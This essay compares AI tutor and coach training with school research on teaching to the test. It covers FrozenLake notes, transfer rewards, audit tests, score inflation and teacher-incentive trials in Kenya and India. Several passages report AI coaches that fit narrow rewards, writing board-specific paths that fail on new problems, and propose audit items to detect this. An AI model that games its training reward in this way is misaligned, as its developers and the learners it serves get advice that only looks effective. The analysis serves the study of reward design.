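Notes on one mathematics problem barely helped the largest actor solve other problems, and they hurt the two smaller actors. Training recovered only 1.4 of the 14.5 points that the smallest actor lost when it got notes. Some of the loss may come from the prompt, which also required the actor to explain which part of the notes it was using and how. A small model may do worse because it has to fit irrelevant advice into its answer.

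For Qwen3-8B, the researchers also compared the two rewards on both measures and concluded: "Each reward improves only the accuracy it was optimized for." The coach trained on retries did not become better at helping with new problems, which comes close to directly demonstrating teaching to the test. The finding is weaker for the cross-instance reward, which improved accuracy on new problems by only 0.4 points, a gain the researchers do not regard as meaningful.

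They explain the difference between the games and mathematics by noting that all FrozenLake boards share the same hidden rules, while a mathematics problem already states everything the solver needs. The choice of probes probably also matters. A note about undoing a percentage change would help with another jacket problem, but it would get no reward if the eight probes were about triangles and prime numbers. A weak note would then score about the same as a good one, so the scores would do little to improve the coach.

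### One note for one board, one note for all boards

The researchers printed one FrozenLake note from each version of the coach. The same-instance note describes this board, with rows and columns counted from zero:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | start | free | hole |
| Row 1 | free | free | hole |
| Row 2 | free | free | goal |

The note lists the positions of both holes and gives a path (down, down, right, right) that follows the left and bottom edges safely to the goal. This is very useful to a player about to replay the same board, but it is an item-specific procedure, since the holes will usually be elsewhere on another board.

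The cross-instance note says that the player starts in the top-left corner, has to reach the bottom-right corner and must avoid the obstacles marked H. These are mostly the rules the researchers had withheld, and they hold on every board. The note also says that obstacles block movement, which is wrong, because a player who steps onto one falls in and loses. It then recommends a path for the whole game, which it says avoids obstacles: down, right, right, down.

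On the board above, it does not. The first move takes the player to row 1, column 0, and the second to the centre. The third takes the player to row 1, column 2, which is a hole, and the game ends one step from the goal.

The note ends with better advice, to prioritize moving down and to go right through empty spaces. A player who follows this advice on the same board goes down twice, then right twice, and wins. The recommended path breaks this rule on its second move, going right although the square below is free.

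The game is small enough to work out how often each kind of advice succeeds. Two holes can occupy the seven squares other than the start and the goal in 21 ways, two of which block every route. The path in the cross-instance note is safe on only six of the remaining 19 boards. The path in the same-instance note is also safe on six, so as a list of moves the "general" path is no more general than the memorised one. Going down whenever the square below is free, and otherwise right, wins on 15. A player who looks ahead can win on all 19 in four moves.

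If these 19 boards are equally likely, the fixed path would earn an average cross-instance reward of 6/19, or 0.32, and the rule about going down would earn 15/19, or 0.79. Training should therefore favour the rule, provided the actor can follow it. But this actor is a small model that wins about 7% of games unaided. Suppose it could follow the fixed path's four moves perfectly but could apply the rule on only a quarter of boards. The path would then earn 0.32 and the rule 0.25, and the coach would learn to write down a fixed path even though its reward came entirely from new boards.

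The rules in the note also have limits. According to the note, the board has three rows and three columns, with the goal at the bottom right. That is true of every probe, so the coach could not be penalised for writing it, but it would mislead a player on a larger board or one with the goal elsewhere. A transfer reward produces advice that generalises only as far as the test problems require. New FrozenLake boards require only a little near transfer, because 250 boards drawn from so few layouts must include many duplicates, and some will match the board that the notes came from.

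One printed note from each coach isn't enough to tell how often either recommends a fixed path. But the cross-instance note shows that a coach trained to help on new problems can still write a procedure that fails on many of them.

### Different prompts as well as different rewards

The contrast between the two notes may not come from the rewards alone, because the researchers also gave the two coaches different prompts. They prompted the same-instance coach for confirmed facts about "this map", including its hazards, and for sequences of actions that worked or failed. They prompted the cross-instance coach for rules and strategies that are useful beyond the current board. Even without reward training, a model would probably write different notes in response to these two prompts.

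Dong and colleagues' earlier experiment supports this. Their prompt asked for general rules in nearly the same words, and they used no reward. Qwen3-1.7B wrote notes on a series of its own FrozenLake games, and its success rate on held-out boards rose from 7.3% to 23.8% when it had the notes in view. Asking for general advice was therefore enough to produce considerable transfer. However, these notes drew on many games, while each note in the Learning to Coach evaluation drew on one.

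A narrow reward may also do less harm when the prompt asks for general advice. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model to read an actor's attempts at three or five tasks and rewrite the actor's instructions. The reward came from replaying those tasks, but the prompt told the model to write for future ones. The trained model beat an untrained one with the same job on most kinds of task it had not trained on, including household chores in a text-based simulation. Shalev and colleagues call the instruction to write for future tasks essential for discouraging overfitting, meaning advice that fits only the tasks just seen. Their reward was also a little broader than the same-instance reward, since one set of instructions had to work for several tasks.

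*UMEM* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) provides evidence that the reward has an effect of its own. The system trains a model to write notes for a memory bank, and a frozen model later retrieves them. All its prompts already forbid specific numbers and names. During training, the note-writer's reward is based on the three questions most similar to the one it has just read about, rather than on that question itself.

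When Ye and colleagues trained the note-writer without these neighbouring questions, 11 of 12 scores fell. The largest drop was on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.1 using the notes went from 51.67% to 41.67%, or six fewer correct answers out of 60. Most of the other drops were between half a point and four points, and the remaining score rose by about two points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the direction is fairly consistent, and a difference in prompts can't explain it.

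Notes from the note-writer trained without the neighbours did at least as well as an untrained note-writer's on nine of the 12 scores, but they did worse on AIME with GPT-5.1, where the untrained note-writer's notes had led to 46.67%. A model can therefore learn something generally useful from a narrow reward and still learn less than it would from a broader one.

With GPT-5.1, the AIME score was 48.33% when training used one neighbour and 46.67% when it used five. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower score to noise from less closely related questions. This fits the mathematics result in Learning to Coach, where the probes were other problems from the collection and the notes contained little that helped solve them. For a tutor, it suggests choosing test problems that share a method with the lesson but differ enough to expose a memorised procedure.

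Within each version of Learning to Coach, the untrained and trained coaches had the same prompts, so the reward can explain the gains from training. The two versions differed in both prompts and reward, so either could explain the differences between them, including those in the printed notes and the finding that each reward improved only its own measure. Separating the two causes would require training a coach on each reward with each kind of prompt, and Learning to Coach tested only two of those four combinations. An ablation that removes the transfer test from a dialogue tutor's reward is closer to tutoring.

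The learner in all these experiments is a language model with notes in front of it, so the setup is more like an open-book exam than a lesson. The model does not have to remember the advice, and it can follow a rule without knowing why the rule works. Dong and colleagues also trained their model to play without the notes as though it still had them, and it then won 31.1% of games. A teacher cannot copy notes into a student's memory this way.

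Notes that help one reader may help another less. In the same experiment, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose to only 18.0% with notes from a larger model, Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.8% with its own notes. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's notes may describe strategies that the smaller one can't carry out. A coach that learns what works for one frozen model could similarly give a child strategies that the child can't use.

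## School score gains checked with a second test

Education researchers have compared rewarded tests with unrewarded ones since at least 1991, in schools where teachers spend months with each class of children. They find or write a second, unrewarded test, called an audit test, and check whether gains on the official test also appear on it. In several well-known cases, most of the gain did not appear on the audit test.

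### An old test given again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district that published each school's results on a commercial multiple-choice test. The district used a test the researchers call Test C until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

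The scores below are grade equivalents, so a score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade. The district tested its third-graders in spring, when the national median for that grade was 3.7.

| Year | Mathematics test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
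| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

In the official results, the district's scores fell when the test changed and had fully recovered by 1990. But on Test C, the third-graders of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The gap between the two tests in 1990 was wider than the table shows, because the publisher of Test C used an older and weaker national sample for comparison. With a more recent sample, the last figure in the table falls to 3.7. The typical school was therefore six months above the national median on the test it was preparing for, but only at the median on Test C, which it had stopped preparing for.

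Nobody gave Test C in 1987, so the study can't show how much of the recovery on Test B was real learning. But two other comparisons support the view that Test B overstated what pupils knew. When the same pupils took both tests in 1990, their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. Because open-ended questions are harder, they used pupils in two other districts to put both tests on one scale. The district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test than on Test B.

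About 136 pupils took a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. Their median mathematics score was at the 78th percentile on both. Koretz and colleagues included this check mainly to see whether pupils still tried on a test that didn't count, and apparently they did. Anyone who had relied on the parallel form alone would have found nothing wrong, and developers of AI tutors could make the same mistake with near-transfer variants, which resemble parallel forms.

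The evidence from reading scores was weaker. Pupils in 1990 were again about four months behind those of 1986 on Test C, but the median school scored about the same on both tests that year. The district's official reading scores had hardly recovered after the switch, so there was little gain to check. The researchers inferred from the scores that teachers were concentrating on content specific to Test B, but this part of their project did not observe lessons.

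### State gains and national gains

Later studies covered whole states, usually with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. NAEP is a federal test taken by samples of pupils, and teachers rarely prepare classes for it. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) summarises studies, including ones of Kentucky and Texas, in which state test gains were two to six times as large as NAEP gains.

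Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to about the 77th percentile. They did not rise at all on NAEP. In Texas, black and Hispanic pupils were catching up with white pupils on the state test, but NAEP did not show the same progress.

The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law signed in 2002, spread such testing to every state. In the first three years of a new testing programme in New York, the average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over a slightly longer period. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents said publicly that the state results were misleading and promised less predictable tests.

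These ratios are only a rough measure of score inflation. NAEP includes material that a state may have chosen not to teach, so even excellent teaching of the state's curriculum might produce a smaller gain on it. A ratio can also be large because the NAEP gain is close to zero. But differences in content alone can't easily explain a gain of three quarters of a standard deviation on one reading test and no gain on another.

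In 1996–97 Chicago began holding back pupils with low scores and putting schools with poor results on probation. The economist Brian Jacob examined whether the rise in scores that followed was genuine. His full study, published in 2005, found sharp gains in mathematics and reading on the test used for these decisions, but younger pupils did no better on a state test that carried no stakes. Jacob summarised the research in *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next.

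Jacob then compared types of question. In mathematics, pupils improved most on computation and basic number concepts, which fits teachers shifting towards skills that are easy to drill. In reading, the gains were spread more evenly. The study attributed the overall rise to test-specific skills and greater effort on test day. Any such study of children is harder to interpret because they can score higher by trying harder, without having learned more. A frozen student model does not have this problem, so an audit of an AI tutor should be easier to interpret.

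### How teachers can predict the questions

Teachers can prepare pupils for unseen questions because tests cover much of the same material each year. In 2014, Jennings and Bearak analysed question-level results from three states and found that the tests favoured some curriculum standards year after year and consistently omitted others. Pupils did better on the standards that had carried more weight in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had noticed the pattern.

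Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz describe how the range of possible questions shrinks in stages. A state's written standards leave out part of the subject, and the test covers only some of the standards. The wording of each standard narrows the range further. Finally, question writers settle on a few ways of presenting the material. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, give the example of a test of straight-line graphs that may always show lines that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero, though nobody decided that pupils needn't understand other lines. They argue that predictable repetition is the root of score inflation.

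Some of the repetition is deliberate, because similar questions make it easier to compare one year's results with the next. The Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, has developed templates for producing near-copies of questions. Its researchers found that near-copies of mathematics questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, were generally easier than questions with the same mathematics in a different style, so familiar presentation seems to help by itself.

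Repetition can also distort comparisons between groups. In New York, the gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils narrowed on the state mathematics tests. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues cite research that traces the narrowing to questions on predictably tested standards.

Test problems for AI tutors can be just as repetitive. TutorRL's training problems, for example, all had a single numerical answer. A tutor could learn to exploit a pattern like this even if no one had noticed it.

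### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Koretz and Béguin describe a test score as a function of many elements of performance,

ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ),

where πᵢ is how well a pupil does on element i. The test weight of that element is λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ, which is how much the score rises when performance on the element improves slightly. Each element also has an inference weight, meaning its importance to whatever people want to conclude from the score. Teachers can inflate scores when the two sets of weights differ.

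Suppose people want to know how well pupils handle percentage changes, and they care equally about discounts and price rises. The test gives discounts a weight of 0.8 and rises a weight of 0.2. At first pupils get half of each kind right, so they score 50%. The teacher then moves time from rises to discounts, and pupils get 70% of discounts and 30% of rises right. Their score is now 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62%, but their average mastery, counting both kinds equally, is still 50%.

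This is reallocation. The pupils are better at discounts, so their result on that topic is accurate, and only the total score is misleading. Reallocation can be good teaching, for example when the neglected material mattered less.

Coaching makes even the result on a single topic misleading, because it teaches pupils to exploit incidental details of the questions. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test recommended memorising the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who has memorised them can find that a right triangle with shorter sides of 6 and 8 has a longest side of 10 without knowing the theorem.

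Cheating, which needs no teaching, includes showing pupils the questions in advance and changing their answers afterwards. The nearest equivalent for an AI tutor is stating the answer, which TutorRL's judges and Sherpa's filter were meant to prevent. An audit test can expose all three, but a low audit score does not show which one occurred. Much of the dispute over the school evidence stems from that ambiguity.

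### Is the cause high stakes or poor security?

Richard Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames inflated scores on lax test security rather than on high stakes. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, reported that elementary pupils in every American state were scoring above the national average. School districts often bought these tests and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand and reuse the same form for years. Because most of the tests carried no formal consequences, Phelps argues that they can't show the effects of high stakes.

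This is a fair criticism of how other writers have used Cannell's figures. The evidence that poor security explains the inflation is much weaker. Phelps measured inflation as the amount by which a state's scores exceeded the level predicted from its NAEP results, and ran a regression on 20 states. The level of security had no significant effect (p = 0.61), and estimated inflation was slightly higher, not lower, where security was tighter. Phelps concedes that this was not a good test of the security explanation, because many states ran several testing programmes and it was unclear which one their answers about security described.

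In the same regression, states with a high-stakes test had less inflation, though the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). This result depends on an adjustment for each state's NAEP score, which was also used to calculate inflation. Any error in a NAEP score would therefore create a false link between low achievement and inflation. Before the adjustment, states with a high-stakes test had slightly more inflation. There are too few states, and the measure is too rough, to tell whether inflation is higher or lower in states with a high-stakes test.

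Phelps also criticizes the 1991 study for presenting preliminary findings, not identifying the district or the tests, and not explaining the stakes. Phelps asks why anyone should expect two different tests to give the same result, especially when curricula change over four years. The secrecy is a real weakness because nobody can repeat the study or compare the tests' content. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political risk, but one district still withdrew a few weeks before testing.

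The researchers had matched their own test to Test B and the district's curriculum, so differences in content can't easily explain the results on it. Leaked questions probably don't explain them either, because pupils should then have done worse on the parallel form, which they didn't. But only about 136 pupils took that form, and they scored higher than the rest of the sample, so cheating in some schools remains possible.

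Phelps also finds the parallel-form result suspicious because, if the official test really had high stakes, pupils should have tried harder on it than on a test that didn't count. But the pressure in this district came from published school results, and it could easily have influenced teachers without mattering much to eight-year-olds.

Research on coaching for the SAT, the American college admissions test, suggests that teachers may not be able to inflate scores by much. One review cited by Phelps found that coaching produced average gains of only 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues reply that schools work differently, and that studies of SAT courses have to compare pupils who chose coaching with those who did not. Teachers can also reshape a whole year of lessons, whereas a course lasts only weeks. Even so, the SAT results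 are a reason to suspect that reallocation accounts for more of the inflation in schools than tricks about question format.

### Real gains alongside cheating

In 2015, a jury convicted 11 Atlanta educators over a conspiracy to alter pupils' answers on state tests. Chad Aldeman's *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains* reports that the city's NAEP results also improved greatly under the superintendent who led the district during the cheating. Among the places compared, Atlanta had the largest gain in eighth-grade mathematics and tied for the largest in eighth-grade reading. Because NAEP is much harder to manipulate than the state tests, Aldeman rejects the idea that Campbell's law makes test data useless.

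The Atlanta case shows that a school system can cheat on its own test and still teach more than before. It does not show that the state scores were accurate, or that the pressure to raise them caused the improvement on NAEP.

### Teaching to a better test

Supporters of test-based accountability argue that if a test covers what pupils should learn, teaching to it is good teaching. The evidence partly supports them. Phelps cites the economist John Bishop, who found that pupils in places with high-stakes graduation exams did better on separate tests with no stakes, even years before graduation. Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, writes in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that when schools tested only simple skills, teachers neglected higher-order thinking. A more demanding test should therefore improve teaching somewhat.

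Even a good test covers only a sample of the subject, and teachers can learn its patterns. Kentucky's state test relied heavily on open-ended questions, yet its scores still rose much faster than the state's NAEP scores. Written answers also need scoring rules, which teachers then teach to. One teacher told researchers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The argument for teaching to a good test works best when the test keeps changing in ways that pupils can prepare for only by understanding the subject.

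### Audit items inside the rewarded test

NAEP is an awkward audit test because it covers only three grades and isn't given every year. It also uses a different scale from state tests, and pupils may not try as hard on it. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting audit items into the rewarded test. If pupils do much better or improve much faster on the routine questions than on the audit items, the scores may be inflated.

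Designers of audit items first decide what the score should mean. They then compare several years of the test to find what recurs and what never appears, and read preparation books to learn which patterns teachers already exploit. Content audit items cover relevant material that the test usually omits, while style audit items present familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For example, a style audit item on Pythagoras's theorem could allow a calculator and have an answer that is not a whole number, so that students can't rely on memorised side ratios.

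If audit items are present from the first year, designers can put them on the same scale as the other questions before anyone has coached for either. But designers then have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may come to recognise the audit items. If designers wait a few years, they can target known patterns, but by then coaching may have made the routine questions look easier than they are for anyone who understands the subject, which leaves no reliable baseline. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets of audit items at the start and rotating them.

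Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried the idea three times on New York's mathematics tests, where other evidence had already established severe score inflation. They first compared the state's standards with those behind NAEP and the Massachusetts tests, and found New York's much narrower. They then grouped past questions by standard to see what recurred.

- The first trial inserted six audit items into a separate field test, which had small samples and pupils with little reason to try.
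- The second put up to four audit items into each version of the official test, so many pupils took them but each saw very few.
- The third used a change made by the state, which had lengthened its test and added standards it had never tested before. The questions on those standards served as audit items.

Pupils might do worse on audit items because the items are harder. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap was wider where teachers had more reason to prepare pupils for the test, especially among pupils who had scored just below the passing mark the year before. A school gains most when these pupils pass. In many of the trials the gap was wider for them, and it was also related to school poverty, as earlier research on test preparation would predict. Other trials found no such difference. The method can detect inflation, but these mixed results came from tests where inflation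 was known to be severe, so if an audit with only a few items found no gap, that would be weak evidence against inflation.

For an AI tutor, an audit item is a held-out problem that breaks the pattern of the rewarded ones. If the rewarded problems are all about discounts, a problem about a price rise can be a content audit item. A discount shown as a graph of old prices against new ones would be a style audit item.

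A developer can avoid several of the difficulties that psychometricians face. They can test students taught by the untrained tutor on both rewarded problems and audit items, then test identical copies of those students taught by the trained tutor. Suppose solve rates are at first 50% on rewarded problems and 40% on audit items, and training raises them to 70% and 45%. The initial ten-point gap may only mean that the audit items are harder, but the gap has grown to 25 points, so most of the improvement has not carried over. The developer can repeat this check throughout training, with as many items as they can write.

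The audit items should not contribute to the reward. Otherwise, the tutor may learn to teach whatever they have in common, and the developer will need new ones. The FrozenLake coach was rewarded on new boards. Testing its rules on a few larger, unrewarded boards with the goal elsewhere would have shown which rules held only on the boards used in training.

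## Teachers paid for test scores in Kenya and India

The audits of American schools compared one test with another but rarely included similar schools without pressure to raise scores, so they can't show how the same teachers would have taught without that pressure. Two randomised trials, one in western Kenya and one in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, rewarded teachers for test scores in some schools and not in others. The results look a good deal like teaching to the test in Kenya, but mostly not in India.

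### Prizes in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, followed 100 primary schools with below-average scores. In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random. The prizes depended on the average score of all pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the district's government exam, so the teachers of those grades won or lost together. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket, worth about $26, to a suit worth about $51, or between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. Each year, 24 of the 50 schools won prizes. The programme was meant to last one year, but the charity extended it to two.

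The charity also gave pupils an exam of its own, with no prizes attached. In the first year this exam was multiple choice, like nearly all the government papers. In the second year most questions were fill-in-the-blank.

The table shows how far pupils in the prize schools were ahead of those in the other 50, in standard deviations. A lead of 0.1 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

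| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000, after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Government exam | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Charity's exam, no prizes | 0.05 | −0.02 | – |

By the second year, the prize schools were clearly ahead on the formula and probably ahead on the government exam, though not on the charity's exam. But the estimates are imprecise, and even the gap between the two exams in 1999 is not statistically significant.

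Glewwe and colleagues attribute roughly two thirds of the gain on the formula to higher attendance at the exam. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exam, the formula counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave absentees 15 marks out of 100 in six subjects and zero in English, an average of about 13. Pupils who sat the exam averaged 38. Each extra pupil who turned up therefore added about 25 marks to the school's total, even if that pupil had learned nothing. In 1999 the prizes raised exam attendance by seven percentage points, which added about 1.8 marks per enrolled pupil, while better answers added about 1.0. The dropout rate did not change, so the extra candidates were children who were already in school.

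A tutor's reward could have a similar weakness, although this is an inference from the Kenyan case. If a developer marks attempts without a readable final answer as wrong, a tutor can raise the solve rate by getting the student to end every attempt with one.

Some of the improvement in marks also seems to have come from exam technique. On the charity's 1999 English paper, the prize schools had a larger advantage on the harder multiple-choice questions (3.6 percentage points) than on the fill-in-the-blank ones (2.2 points), and their pupils were more likely to get at least one multiple-choice question right. This suggests they had learned to guess rather than leave blanks, but there were only four such questions, so the evidence is weak. On the government exam, the effect was largest in the paper on geography, history and Christian religion, which probably requires the most memorising.

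Teachers' behaviour fits this account. They were absent about 20% of the time before the prizes, and the prizes did not change this. Observers saw no change in how they taught. Three quarters of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more of it than pupils elsewhere. Teachers did hold more preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. In the second year, headmasters in prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report these sessions.

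After the prizes ended, attendance at the exam fell back to the level of the other schools, and the lead on the formula disappeared. The marks don't show whether pupils kept what they had gained, although critics of performance pay sometimes take these declines as proof that nothing lasted. The lead of 0.08 on the government exam in 2000 is so uncertain that pupils may have kept all of the previous year's gains or none of them.

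The prizes did no measurable harm either. If preparation sessions had replaced better teaching, scores on the charity's exam should have fallen, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign of a fall.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report a larger trial in government-run rural primary schools. From 2005, teachers in 100 schools could earn a bonus for the improvement of their own pupils, and teachers in another 100 could earn one for the improvement of the whole school. A further 100 schools had no bonus. The first-year formula was

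bonus = 500 rupees × (gain in average score, in percentage points, − 5),

with nothing for gains of five points or less. If a class's average rose from 30% to 42%, its teacher would earn 500 × 7, or 3,500 rupees, when a typical monthly salary was about 8,000. The five-point threshold allowed for what pupils had forgotten over the summer before the opening test. The researchers dropped it in the second year, when they could compare one spring with the next.

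Every pupil counted towards the average, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. Outside examiners ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and had the papers marked centrally the same day.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu, the local language. The researchers checked in several ways whether these gains reflected real learning.

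An Indian testing firm, Educational Initiatives, wrote the tests with both mechanical and conceptual questions. Mechanical questions followed the format of textbook exercises, while conceptual questions tested the same knowledge or skill in an unfamiliar way. As an invented example, a mechanical question might be 3 × 4, and a conceptual one might show three rows of four dots and ask for the calculation that gives the total. About 70% of the questions were mechanical. Pupils in the bonus schools did significantly better on both kinds, and the improvement did not differ significantly between them. The published article gives no separate figures for the two kinds, so the conceptual gain could have been somewhat smaller.

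The conceptual questions resemble the style audit items that Koretz and Béguin proposed, except that they counted towards the bonus, so a teacher who drilled only the textbook exercises would have missed part of it.

Other checks support this. In the second year, the bonus schools led by 4.3 percentage points on questions that had appeared in an earlier test and by 3.9 points on new ones. They led by 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 3.7 points on the rest. The difference between formats was significant only in second-year Telugu, where the leads were 4.2 and 2.7 points, so exam technique may have contributed there.

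Teachers earned no bonus for results in science and social studies. In the first year, schools learned only a week in advance that pupils would be tested in these subjects, and in the second year they knew that the results would not count. The bonus schools still finished 0.11 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies. Pupils who had improved in mathematics and especially in Telugu also did better in these subjects, and once the researchers allowed for that improvement, the bonus schools had almost no remaining advantage. Teachers appear to have done nothing special for science. Their pupils probably did better because they had learned more Telugu, which helped them read the questions or follow the lessons. Glewwe and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the Indian results, warned that exam technique could also carry over from one subject to another.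 Pupils made similar gains on questions that were not multiple choice, which makes this less likely to be the main reason.

As in Kenya, teachers did not come to school more often, and classroom observers saw no difference in teaching. In interviews, 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had made special preparations for the end-of-year tests, compared with 32% in other schools. More of them also mentioned extra homework (42% against 20%), practice tests (30% against 14%) and classes outside school hours (16% against 5%). The Kenyan teachers' claims about homework are a reason to be careful with such answers. But the Indian teachers mentioned these activities without being asked about them specifically, and pupils of those who mentioned extra classes or practice tests tended to gain more.

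Teachers in both countries responded mainly by preparing pupils for the test. In Andhra Pradesh, pupils also did better on unfamiliar questions and in other subjects, so more test preparation doesn't by itself show that pupils learned only what was tested.

All these scores come from tests taken while the bonuses were still running, so they don't show what pupils would have retained without them. A longer follow-up that Muralidharan published in 2012 found that the effects of the individual bonuses persisted. That is encouraging, but effects that persist over several years of a bonus scheme don't show how much pupils would retain after the teaching stopped.

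### Why the results differed

The two programmes differed in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 4–8 | 1–5 |
| Who shared the reward | The whole school | The whole school, or each teacher separately |
| Size of reward | 21–43% of a month's salary, for about half the schools | About 3% of a year's salary on average |
| Rewarded test | Existing government exam in seven subjects, mostly multiple choice | New test in two subjects, with mixed formats |
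| Expected duration | One year, then one more | Likely to continue, but not guaranteed |
| Gain on the rewarded test after two years | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The Indian trial can isolate the effect of one of these differences because it assigned group and individual bonuses at random. Both types of bonus worked about equally well in the first year. After two years, pupils were ahead by 0.28 standard deviations where each teacher earned a separate bonus and by 0.15 where the school shared one, though the difference was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057). A shared bonus gives each teacher a reason to leave the work to others, and this problem may have been worse in Kenya, where a typical school had 12 teachers, compared with three in India.

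On the rewarded tests, the gain of 0.15 from shared bonuses in India was almost the same as the 0.14 from shared prizes in Kenya. The results differ more on whether learning spread beyond those tests. The main Indian results combine both kinds of bonus, so they can't show whether shared bonuses alone would have produced the gains in science and social studies.

Even the disagreement about whether gains spread to unrewarded tests is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the charity's exam in 1999 runs from about −0.14 to 0.11, so a true gain as large as the Indian one in science is barely possible. The unrewarded Kenyan test was also easier than the government exam and had a different format, but it covered English and mathematics, which the government exam also tested, while the unrewarded Indian tests covered other subjects than the rewarded ones.

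Test design may explain why the Kenyan and Indian results differed, but neither trial varied the test. The Kenyan exam had a predictable format that rewarded guessing, while the Indian test included unfamiliar questions and required more written answers. Every bonus school in Andhra Pradesh took papers with conceptual questions, so nobody knows whether teachers would have taught differently without them.

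Muralidharan and Sundararaman put more weight on how little teaching took place before the bonuses. They follow the economist Derek Neal, who adds a normal level of effort to the multitask model. Suppose an hour of good teaching is worth 1 to the pupils and an hour of drill is worth 0.6. A teacher who taught well for two hours a day responds to a bonus by teaching well for one hour and drilling for four. The pupils now get 3.4 instead of 2, although a smaller share of the time goes to good teaching. If the teacher had already been teaching well for five hours, the same response would cut the value from 5 to 3.4.

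About a quarter of teachers in Indian primary schools were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suspect that good teaching and exam preparation are not very different in India, where exams dominate schooling. Two American trials of performance pay, in New York and Tennessee, found no effect on learning, which fits the argument about effort. Social Programs That Work, which reviews evidence on social policy, cautions against applying the Indian findings to schools where teachers work harder. Low effort may help explain why neither the Kenyan nor the Indian programme did visible harm, but it can't easily explain why the two programmes' results differed, because Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often as Indian teachers.

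The length of the schemes may also help explain the difference in results. Teachers who expect a scheme to end within a year have little reason to build skills that pupils will only show later, and Glewwe and colleagues accept that a permanent programme might have worked better. They also point out that Kenyan teachers often change schools, which would weaken the incentive to build such skills under any scheme. Because the pupils' ages, the subjects and the countries' teacher training also differed, we cannot tell from comparing the two trials which cause mattered most.

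Developers of AI tutors are in a better position, because they can train the same model several times and change only the test or only the length of training. The argument about effort may also apply to AI tutors, though this is speculative. An untrained tutor that mostly gives away answers is a little like a teacher who is rarely in class. Even a narrow reward could improve it at first, and the harm from drilling might appear only later, once the tutor teaches well enough for drilling to displace better teaching.

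### When to announce the questions

Economists have also asked how much teachers and pupils should know about a test in advance. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares the problem to catching speeding drivers when the police can watch only part of a road. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers who are easily deterred will slow down everywhere, but those who badly want to speed may decide the risk is small and speed along the whole road. Announcing the positions would at least make those drivers slow down where the police are watching.

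In an invented example, a syllabus has 100 facts, the test asks about 20 of them, and each correct answer is worth 10 points to the pupil. If the questions are secret, each fact has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 points on average. A quick pupil, for whom learning a fact takes 1 point's worth of effort, will learn all 100. A slower pupil, for whom it takes 5 points' worth, will learn none. If the teacher announces the 20 facts, learning each of them is worth the full 10 points and learning the others is worth nothing, so both pupils learn exactly those 20. The slower pupil therefore learns 20 more facts than with secret questions, and the quick pupil learns 80 fewer.

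Lazear concludes that the exact requirements should be announced to pupils who find learning hard, and that the best rule also depends on the cost of monitoring. In the example, a test with 60 questions would make each fact worth 6 points even if the questions were secret, so both pupils would learn the whole syllabus and there would be no reason to announce the questions.

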